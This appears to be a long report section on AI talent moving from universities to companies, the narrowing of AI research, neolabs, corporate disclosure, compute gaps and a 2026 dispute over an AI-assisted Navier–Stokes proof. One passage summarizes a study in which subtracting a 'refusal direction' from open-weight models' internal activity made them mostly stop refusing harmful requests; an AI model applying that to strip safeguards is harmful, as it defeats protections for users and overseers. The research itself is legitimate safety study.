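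### What students lose when professors leave

A professor who leaves a university also stops teaching there. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) examines how these departures affected students who later founded AI companies. Gofman and Jin identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 started companies.

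Gofman and Jin compared universities that lost many tenured AI professors with those that lost few. Where departures were one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between universities), nearly 5% fewer students founded AI start-ups, and those who did raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding on average. The effect appeared only when the professors had left four to six years before the students graduated, which for many students was before they arrived. Students who had overlapped with the professors could still learn from them.

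This timing fits the idea that students missed out on specialized knowledge. Gofman and Jin also tested other explanations. The affected universities did not attract fewer winners of prestigious PhD fellowships after the professors left, which suggests that the best applicants had not gone elsewhere. The local economy is an unlikely cause because the effect was stronger among the 87% of founders who had moved to another city. Start-ups in other areas of information technology were unaffected, which makes a general decline of the university unlikely. The effect was largest when the departing professors specialized in deep learning, the approach behind today's AI models. These professors were hard to replace at the time.

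The study covers only 504 founders, and start-up founders differ from independent experts. But the same reasoning should apply to students who would have become professors, government advisers or safety researchers. A company that hires a professor may therefore reduce the supply of outside experts for years, which a count of departures does not show. The effect may be weaker now that deep learning is a standard subject and many more people can teach it.

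### What companies offer besides money

Researchers also move because companies let them do work that universities cannot afford. In Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018), Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor then spending most of his time at Facebook, said that Facebook's researchers set their own agendas and could publish results that made the company look bad. They also had plenty of data and computing power and spent less time applying for grants. Facebook encouraged professors to split their time between the company and their university so they could keep advising students, as Malik did.

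Company laboratories made some of the field's most important discoveries in this period and published them openly. The transformer came from Google, and researchers elsewhere, including at universities, have built on it. If its inventors had stayed in academia, they might have written more papers but lacked the computing power to show how well the design worked. Studies that compare a researcher's papers before and after a move are all limited in this way, because they cannot measure how important any one paper was.

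Malik's description is now eight years old, and companies have since become much more secretive about their most capable models. Lynch reports that leading AI companies' average score on an annual index of how much they disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40 points in the latest edition. Companies that disclose little about their models can still let staff publish other research, but a researcher who joins a frontier developer today will probably have less freedom than Malik had.

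### Where new PhDs have gone since 2022

The best evidence about the effects of moving predates the current boom, which followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Akcigit and colleagues measured output for people who moved between 2004 and 2018. Miserocchi and colleagues followed movers for five years in data that end in 2023, so they could include only moves up to 2018. The departures that Gofman and Jin studied also end in 2018. None of these studies can show how much people published after joining a frontier developer in 2024 or 2025. The drop in publishing after a move could be larger now because companies have more to keep secret.

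Newer data show where people work but not what they do there. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities who took jobs in industry rose from 280 in 2022 to 288 in 2024, while the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share of those going to academia, government or industry fell from 77% to 65%. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the story of an academic "brain drain".

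These figures challenge the idea that companies take a larger share of graduates every year. But industry still hired twice as many graduates as academia did, and the figures cover only people starting their careers, not professors who might leave. The change could also have happened because companies did not want more new PhDs, rather than because universities became better at competing for them. Industry hired about the same number each year while the total number of graduates grew by 22%, so the additional graduates had to work elsewhere.

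Many academic jobs for new PhDs are temporary. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients*, a table of US government statistics, covers everyone who received a computing PhD in 2024. Of those with a definite job, 63% were going to industry and 30% to academia, and about six in ten of the academic jobs were tenure-track. These percentages exclude the further fifth of all graduates who had definite plans for a postdoc. Including them lowers industry's share to just under half. Postdocs are among the people big firms are most likely to hire away after a successful paper, so some of the 145 who chose academia in 2024 may not stay long.

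The shift toward academia may not have lasted. Stanford HAI's figures come from an annual survey by the Computing Research Association (CRA), whose members include most North American computer science departments. In CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, industry was still the top destination for new computing PhDs from US universities, and its share had grown. These figures cover all of computing, so AI graduates could still be moving toward academia.

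About 70% of the AI researchers who left academia remained in industry within the following five years, according to Akcigit and colleagues, which suggests that a substantial minority returned to universities. Those who return can bring knowledge of how companies work that a lifelong academic would lack. But the 70% figure also predates the boom, and people who have since gotten used to much higher pay may be less willing to give it up.

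Universities can still fill many of their jobs. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) finds that the supply of computing PhDs is largely keeping up with demand for research faculty at leading universities. It reports shortages at universities that focus on teaching and in national security jobs in government and industry. These findings are consistent with the field training enough people overall, but a department may fill a vacancy without replacing the particular expertise it lost.

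The number of faculty jobs may be shrinking. In the departments that CRA tracks over time, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025 and full professors by 5.4%. Departments expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the next year, which might reverse some of this. AI companies did not necessarily cause the decline, since universities also lose professors to budget shortfalls and retirement.

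New enrollments in computer science PhD programs also fell by 15% in 2025, although the number of degrees awarded reached a record because the students graduating had started years earlier. American universities depend heavily on people from abroad, who earned 55% of the country's PhDs in AI software fields in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Lynch reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. If that continues, American universities could have fewer AI experts even if companies stopped raising their offers.

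## Has AI research become narrower?

Several teams have sorted large collections of AI papers by topic to find out whether research has become narrower. Those that compare employers find that companies publish on a narrower range of topics than universities do. The evidence that the whole field is narrowing is weaker, and none of these studies has shown that companies are the cause. Experts leaving universities for companies would not necessarily narrow the field, since companies may let them pursue unusual projects. A field can also grow enormously while nearly everyone works on variations of one method.

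### How to measure variety

Research diversity is how widely and evenly researchers spread their effort over topics and methods. A common measure is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory. If a share *p*ᵢ of a field's papers is about topic *i*, the field's entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the topics. Entropy is high when it is hard to guess the topic of a paper picked at random.

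Imagine­d fields can illustrate the measure. Suppose two fields each have 100 papers and four topics. In the first, every topic has 25 papers, so each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the entropy is 2. In the second, one topic has 85 papers and the others have five each. The large topic contributes about 0.20 and each small one about 0.22, so the entropy is 0.85. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular topics that would produce the same entropy, which is 4 for the first field and 1.8 for the second.

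Entropy doesn't measure how different the topics are. A field split evenly between recognizing cats and recognizing dogs scores the same as one split evenly between neural networks and symbolic logic. The Rao-Stirling index corrects for this by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results. If cats and dogs are 0.1 apart and neural networks and logic are 0.9 apart, the first field scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. Weitzman's measure uses only the distances, so it stays high as long as somebody is still working on each unusual topic, even if 99% of researchers work on other topics.

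These scores all depend on how the researcher defines a topic. Papers on cancer, tax law and driving count as three topics even if they all use the same kind of model, so a field can look varied by topic while its methods converge.

### The first large test

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020, revised 2022), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos applied these measures to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 and identified roughly 110,000 as AI research, using the site's own AI categories and a search for AI terms in other fields. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, producing 750 topics. The researchers discarded 193 of these as too general or too hard to interpret.

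The diversity of AI research, measured by entropy or the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 as deep learning spread to new problems, then leveled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure mostly leveled off earlier, though one version kept rising until a drop in 2020, a year for which the data are incomplete. The researchers repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI papers, a different algorithm, and equal numbers of papers from each year. The results were similar, though some of these checks showed a slight decline.

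Klinger and colleagues mostly found that variety stopped growing, so "narrowing" is a strong word for their result. Their measures are also relative. Of the AI papers in the collection, 60% appeared after 2018, so a minority topic could attract more papers every year while its share of the total shrank. Klinger and colleagues accept that their scores may understate the range of ideas being explored as the field grows.

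The comparison between companies and everyone else used repeated random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, since a larger collection will cover more topics simply because of its size. Papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure.

The difference is less clear among individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organizations with at least 75 AI papers each, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 estimates, but only five of those differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. In their first draft, they attributed the gap to a few prolific technology companies. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were also among the least diverse organizations for their size, alongside Google and Microsoft, although these estimates are imprecise. Smaller universities seem to have contributed much of the variety.

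Companies accounted for only about a tenth of participation in AI papers, so their own publications could not have narrowed the field much. Companies may have had more effect by influencing other researchers' work. Papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for the rest, and still received about twice as many after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and year. About 60% of company papers also had a university co-author. But Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest tracking whether researchers change topics after they move to a company or start collaborating with one.

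### Narrower topics, more citations

A later study, Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), also found that university papers covered more diverse topics than company papers in all four areas it examined: computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Houssard studied about 9,250 papers with publicly available code and measured diversity by the entropy of their topics, averaged over 1,000 random samples of equal size. Papers with a company author also tended to combine topics in more conventional ways.

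Teams with both university and company authors chose topics much like those of teams with only company authors. Houssard takes this as a sign that a single company author is enough to shift a project's topic toward industry's interests. The similarity could equally mean that companies seek out professors who already share those interests. Comparing the same professors' topics before and after they begin such a collaboration would help distinguish between these explanations.

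Houssard found the opposite pattern in the code, where company projects used a wider mix of programming languages than university projects. This is probably because companies were building software for other people to use, whereas university code often exists only to support a paper. A company can therefore work on a narrow set of problems and still use a wide range of engineering skills.

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) scored the novelty of AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by how unusual their combinations of cited sources were. A robotics paper that draws on insect biology, for example, would score higher than one that cites only other robotics papers. In 2020, the median university team scored 2.8 times as high as the median company team. But company papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than university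 papers to be among the most-cited 10% within five years. In 2022, companies produced 25 notable state-of-the-art models and universities produced two.

The differences remained after Liang and colleagues adjusted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Papers by mixed teams were highly cited but no more novel than those by company teams.

Unusual citations are only a rough guide to originality, because a model design that changes the whole field may cite only ordinary papers on neural networks, and a paper with a strange mix of sources may lead nowhere. Still, the results fit a division of labor in which universities search widely and companies develop what looks promising. If so, companies that hire too many of the researchers who search widely may eventually have fewer good ideas to develop. Jurowetzki and colleagues' finding that researchers do less novel work after moving to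 industry is consistent with this concern.

### What has happened since 2020

The data in *A narrowing of AI research?* end two years before ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers the years since then, using 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of all papers. Work on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, grew from about 130 papers in 2022 to 2,100 in 2025. Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, grew steadily rather than suddenly. Work on machine translation, once a central topic at the main conference on language processing, has been flat since 2022.

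The number of papers without a language-model keyword almost doubled over the same three years, from about 8,400 to 16,100, although many of these probably used language models without making them the subject. Whether the conferences look narrower depends on how broadly one defines a topic. Work on language models dominates the field if it all counts as one topic, but the field looks much more varied if reasoning, translation and medical advice count as separate topics.

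In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording differed between randomly chosen pairs of papers, which avoided the problem of defining topics. They used the full text of 2.5 million papers from five disciplines. Each pair's score runs from 0, for identical word frequencies, to 1, for no words in common. The average score for computer science fell almost linearly from 2015 to 2025, by a total of about 0.03 according to their fitted trend. It also fell when they compared only scientific terms. The averages for mathematics and physics barely changed.

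This is the best recent evidence of convergence, but it covers all of computer science. AI has grown as a share of the discipline, which would make computer science papers more alike even if AI research had not narrowed. If AI rose from 30% to 60% of papers, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 9% to 36%. Some of the similarity may also come from format. In the biomedical sciences, most of the apparent decline in diversity disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases about licensing and authors' roles. They report this correction only for the biomedical fields, but computer science papers have become more standardized too. The share that follow a common seven-section outline rose from 1% to 19%.

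Bekkerman and colleagues studied whether AI writing tools were making science more uniform. Computer science began growing more uniform long before those tools were available, and the trend has slowed slightly since about 2021. They attribute the growing uniformity to the discipline's established patterns, as researchers concentrate on deep learning and generative AI. The recent license-and-hire deals also came too late to have started the trend. However, companies were already recruiting AI professors in 2015, and the study does not separate company papers from university papers.

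### Perhaps one approach simply works

Researchers may be converging because they have found something good. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay about the study by Klinger and colleagues, concedes that concentration may make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends. Some variety exists only because researchers are slow to abandon old methods. If a fifth of a field's researchers still worked on a method that had failed for decades, the field would have higher entropy than if they had all moved on, but it would probably make less progress.

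The history of language models supports this objection. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, a survey by the investment firm Radical Ventures, says that OpenAI committed to training ever larger transformers when the approach was still unproven. The results persuaded most of the field. Fiercely competing frontier developers in the United States and China have since built their main products on similar models. They would have a strong incentive to switch if they knew of something better.

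However, a field stuck with an inferior method could look much the same. Suppose method A has received $10 billion of investment and solves 80% of a set of tasks, while method B has received $100 million and solves 40%. With another $10 billion each, A would reach 90% and B would reach 95%. A student who needs to publish within a year will choose A, and so will a company with a product to launch. Each choice is sensible, but nobody finds out what B could do. Economists call this lock-in. Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which outlived the mechanical typewriters it was designed for because so many people had learned to use it.

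Klinger and colleagues describe economic models that explain why competition may not keep research from narrowing. In one, by Daron Acemoglu, researchers neglect a second-best technology even though society would benefit from having it ready in case circumstances change. In another, by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, firms race toward whichever discovery will pay soonest and pass over projects with larger but later benefits. Neither model requires a monopoly, so even a field with fifty competing companies could get locked into one line of research. Breaking up the largest developers would therefore not necessarily make research more varied.

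### The hardware lottery

Lock-in can also start with hardware and software. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the tools available, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had worked out most of the algorithms it needed by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the method for adjusting a neural network's parameters. But ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, because data had to pass one step at a time between the processor and its memory. The popular programming languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, were designed for symbolic logic, which was also the mainstream approach to AI. A few groups built special chips for neural networks but could not afford to keep improving them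 without a large market.

GPUs happened to solve the problem because engineers had developed them for graphics and video games, which also require many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Today's hardware suits deep learning. Hooker reports that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so chipmakers design for methods they expect to last. Methods that need different operations run slowly. One example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. Paul Barham and Michael Isard found that these networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A student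 who tried them might conclude that the idea was bad when the problem was a lack of fast code.

Capsule networks might have fallen short on ideal hardware too. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded under different conditions. An idea that loses the hardware lottery can also succeed later, as deep learning did, although that took decades.

It can be hard even to tell which ideas suit current chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which writes a whole block of text at once and then refines it. But Radical Ventures reports that supporters of text diffusion see speed as its main advantage. Diffusion models can do more of their work in parallel than ordinary language models, which produce one word fragment at a time and have to wait for data to arrive from memory.

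Nvidia's interest in varied model designs also has a limit, because it has less to gain from a method that would run best on a completely different kind of chip.

### How to tell good convergence from lock-in

Counting papers cannot settle this, because researchers would gather around deep learning in either case. The "established patterns" that Bekkerman and colleagues describe could be the habits of a field that has learned what works or of one that has stopped looking. Other kinds of evidence would help more:

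- **Rates of improvement.** A neglected method will usually lose a direct comparison, as neural networks did for decades. It is more informative to train each method at several sizes, with equally good code, and see how fast it improves. If the neglected method gains more from each doubling of compute, its weakness may be due to a lack of investment.
- **Performance on suitable hardware.** If a method becomes competitive once somebody writes efficient code or builds a chip for it, the equipment was holding it back. If it still loses, researchers were probably right to drop it.
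- **Choices made under less pressure.** Suppose a funder gave some researchers long grants by lottery, with plenty of compute. If they mostly chose the dominant approach anyway, pressure to publish would be a poor explanation for its popularity. If they chose other methods and did well, it would look like lock-in.

A few researchers are trying to compare language models directly with alternatives. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models are a dead end. In a study posted on October 29, 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero report that a small model trained on suitable data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. This is some evidence that the dominant approach wastes effort on size. But language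 models already write software and answer questions on almost any subject, and a better internal picture of the world does not by itself enable the small model to do the same. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the result, because he runs a company pursuing an alternative to language models.

### New companies with other ideas

LeCun's company is one of many start-ups that investors call neolabs, in which well-known researchers pursue a technical breakthrough before they have a product. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs that raised about $40 billion over three years. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of an analysis by the investment firm Leonis Capital, gives figures of 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion since 2024. The longer list includes companies that apply AI to robotics or science, not all of which are looking for an alternative to current methods. Both firms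 are investors, and Radical Ventures owns stakes in several of the companies it describes.

Radical Ventures sorts the neolabs that aim at general intelligence by what they think today's language models lack:

| Approach | The idea | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Learn from video, sensors and interaction to predict how an environment will change | World Labs, AMI, Decart |
| Self-improvement | Let models propose and test changes to their own design | Recursive, Inherent |
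| Reinforcement learning | Discover new things by trial and error in simulations, beyond what people have written down | Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection |
| Continual learning | Keep updating the model's parameters after its initial training | Core Automation, Adaption Labs |
| Diffusion | Write whole blocks of text and refine them | Inception Labs |
| Energy-based models | Search for the complete answer that best satisfies a set of constraints | Logical Intelligence, Flapping Airplanes |

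This is real variety, and much of it came out of the large companies. More than 40 neolab founders used to work at DeepMind, where they learned from expensive projects that few universities could have paid for. Others came straight from universities, including the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, who founded Noeri and raised $110 million from Menlo, Nvidia and others for work on self-improving AI (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). A promising researcher who disagrees with Google's or Meta's direction can now raise more money than most computer science departments will ever have.

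But the approaches are more alike than they look in the table. Most are new ways to design or train neural networks, and frontier developers already use reinforcement learning heavily. Radical Ventures finds that Nvidia invests in more of these companies than any other strategic investor. Compute typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, and Radical Ventures thinks guaranteed access to compute limits neolabs more than money does. A neolab whose method needed an unusual chip would have trouble getting that chip.

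The neolabs also have far less money than the companies they hope to overtake. The neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, while the frontier developers have raised almost $400 billion. AMI, LeCun's company, raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). At the rate OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, that would last a little over a week. If AMI fails, it will be hard to tell whether world models were a bad idea or a billion dollars was too little to test them.

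By late 2026 the neolabs had produced little relative to the money they had raised. Leonis Capital found that most of its 119 companies had no revenue and some had no product.

- AMI is still mainly a research project. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May proved a result about what its models should learn to predict, but also showed that current models remain brittle.
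- World Labs released Atlas to developers in November, according to *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI.
- Accelerated Understanding unveiled what it calls a different type of AI model in August. It can handle inputs and outputs too large for a single computer, as AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) explains.
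- Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded to speed up scientific progress, had only just raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

Some of these companies may move back toward the mainstream, since start-ups that need customers have good reason to sell what customers already know how to use. Radical Ventures lists Reflection among the companies that doubt language models can discover anything new, but Reflection's first open-weight release, Beam, competes with language models from China.

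Large firms may also absorb neolabs. Radical Ventures considers this the most likely outcome, whether through a purchase or a license-and-hire deal, but does not say how many have already been absorbed. Nvidia's talks with Reflection could produce an early example. Among the previous generation of start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all stopped competing at the frontier after such deals. A team with an unusual method might get far more compute at Google than it had alone, but managers could move it to the company's main model whenever a competitor pulled ahead.

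### Whether safety research follows the same pattern

None of the studies above separately measures the diversity of AI safety research, which is the study of how to make AI systems reliable and keep them under control. The closest evidence comes from Klinger and colleagues, who found topics in which companies or universities were overrepresented. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, while universities devoted more to the legal and ethical effects of AI and the security of connected devices. This suggests that the two groups had different concerns, so losing either one would have left gaps. But a handful of topics cannot show whether safety research was becoming narrower, and the data end in August 2020, before most current work on the safety of language models.

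There is reason to expect safety research to follow the rest of the field, because safety researchers need systems to study and the most important ones are now large language models. This shared focus has an advantage, since a technique that one team develops on an open-weight model has a fair chance of working on a competitor's model. The research would be less useful if one of the neolabs succeeded with a different kind of system. For instance, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning could do little with a world model that plans without words.

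To test directly whether safety research has become narrower, researchers could sort safety papers by method, such as studying a model's internal workings, training it on human feedback, monitoring its behavior or proving mathematically what it can do. They could then calculate the entropy for each year and compare companies with universities, as Klinger and colleagues did for AI as a whole. Sorting by topic alone would not be enough, since ten papers on ten different dangers might all use the same technique. Researchers would also need a way to count the safety work that companies do but never publish.

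## What can researchers outside the large firms still study?

Safety researchers' choice of what to study depends partly on what they can access. With an ordinary paid account, they can see how a frontier model answers questions. They may need its parameters to learn how it produces those answers, and its training data to learn where the answers came from. In late 2026, outsiders can get both the parameters and the training data for some capable models, but not for the most capable ones.

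### What different studies require

Researchers can do many studies of a model's behavior with only a user account. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model gives worse medical advice to poorer patients. It writes 500 descriptions of symptoms, makes two copies of each that differ only in the patient's job, and gives them to the model. Doctors then grade the answers without being told the patient's job. This costs little, but the developer may change or withdraw the model halfway through, and the team can't look inside it to see why the answers differ. Some safety tests also break the developer's terms of service, so the testers may need a contract or legal protection.

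Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and an API doesn't provide them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. They then calculated the average difference in activity between the two kinds of request. When they removed this difference from the models' activity, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

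Open-weight models remain a few months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies. According to UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, the performance gap almost closed in 2024 and widened to 3.3% in 2025. The largest open-weight models are also hard to run. A model with a trillion parameters needs 13 Nvidia H100 chips just to store them at one byte each.

Training data are much harder to get. With the data, a team could test whether a model's benchmark scores reflect skill or memory. It would search the data for each test question, then compare the model's accuracy on questions that appear there with its accuracy on the rest. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so anyone can run this test on them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies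 and found that none gives enough information about the overlap between its main model's training data and test questions.

Some questions can be studied only with checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developer saves during training. By running the same test on each checkpoint, researchers can find out, for example, when a model begins to flatter its users and what data it had just been trained on. Ai2 also releases checkpoints, and in 2023 the nonprofit research group EleutherAI published 154 for each of the 16 models in its Pythia collection. The largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, so researchers can't use the collection to study behaviors that appear only in much larger models. Frontier developers generally do not release their checkpoints.

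To find out which part of training causes a behavior, researchers would ideally repeat the training with one step left out. They would need the developer's code, settings and data, and a lot of compute.

### How much developers disclose

Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. Four had open-source training code, and the other 11 came with restrictions or unclear terms. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source code as had unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training dataset size or training time for several of their largest models.

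The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Its 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 about the resources that went into a model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its distribution and use. One is whether the company discloses how much compute the final training run used, and another is whether outsiders could reproduce its risk tests. Companies earn points for disclosing their practices, even bad ones. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit reports about their practices, collected public information on six that did not, and let the companies respond to the scores.

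The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of this swing comes from changes in method. In 2024 companies were first asked to submit reports, and many disclosed information they had never published. The 2025 edition replaced many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that submit reports tend to score higher.

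Individual companies' scores show more clearly what changed. Anthropic's fell by 5 points, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The new indicators still affect these comparisons, but some companies plainly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the compute and energy it used for training in 2024 but withheld both in 2025. Three major developers of open-weight models (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged only 30. IBM scored 95, which shows that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the list, although IBM has less to lose than a company competing at the frontier.

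Companies have also made it harder for their own researchers to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, drawing on interviews with current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had added layers of review and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Some of the staff said the company had held back results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. In December 2025 *Wired*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. These accounts are mostly anonymous and the people who gave them may have been frustrated, but they are consistent with the drop in publishing that economists have measured among researchers who join large firms.

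### The gap in computing power

Even complete disclosure would not let most universities repeat a frontier developer's work. Training a language model takes roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip manages 400 trillion operations per second in practice, a company with 10,000 chips could train this model in 18 days. A university group with eight chips would need 62 years.

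*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology firms and the top 50 universities increased their share of papers at AI conferences, while the share from lower-ranked universities fell. Ahmed and Wahed attributed this to unequal access to compute, but they inferred that from the papers' topics and did not observe how many chips each university had. Firms also had more data and could pay higher salaries, so compute may explain only part of the change. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models. Academics had increasingly turned to studying models that companies had already trained.

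Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions about the computing power available to them. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with it at three out of five or lower. The sample was small and is now two years old. But the team also found that academics could do more with their chips than they might assume. EleutherAI had trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters on 64 GPUs in three days. With more efficient settings, academics could train the same model on four GPUs in 18 days.

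Since then, universities have gained better chips and, in some countries, access to public computing programs, but the companies' computing power has grown much faster. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

### Mathematicians and better-equipped firms

In 2026 mathematicians were competing with companies whose tools they used. The best-known case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A Millennium Prize Problem worth $1 million asked whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem allowed for versions with and without a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

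Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. They used a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid, and they had help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's Codex. By August 15 they had shown that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force could reach infinite speeds in the Euler equations, a simpler version that leaves out friction within the fluid.

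OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what the company did after its researchers heard rumors on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The researchers set a new internal model, still in training, to work on all the open ones. About 100 AI agents solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, where a group of about 10,000 found a proof for the version with a force 88 hours after the effort began. Another 17 hours of work produced a form of the proof that the proof-checking program Lean could verify.

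OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. That equals thirty research grants of $500,000 each, or what OpenAI plans to spend on compute every three hours in 2026.

Buckmaster questioned how OpenAI had chosen the same approach so quickly. He considered its proof's use of an outside force "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, and he said he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. According to Buckmaster, when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster stressed that he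 was not accusing anyone of using his data and called for an independent investigation.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says that it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem, including those with a force, and that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career and said he had withdrawn it immediately. In his first message to Alpöge, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he offered the pair "all the academic accolades" for the result.

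Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing a rumor that turned out to concern Buckmaster and Alpöge. The similarity in approach is weak evidence that OpenAI used the pair's drafts. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a method Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI says nobody looked at the pair's data, but that leaves open whether its models were trained on it. The company said at first that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months, a period that would include the August 15 breakthrough, could not have influenced the model. Checking that claim would require access to OpenAI's training records, whereas anyone can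 check the proof by running Lean.

The episode may discourage mathematicians from sharing unfinished work. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, wrote that even a rumor could now trigger a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original researchers had finished with it. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own results far earlier than planned because of outside events (Tao 2026). Nobody appears to have measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive since then.

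Tao was also concerned about what mathematicians lose when a machine solves a problem for them. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, he explained that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasting (Tao, 2026). He saw much of the value in the ideas people would develop while looking for a solution, and thought a mostly AI-generated one could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

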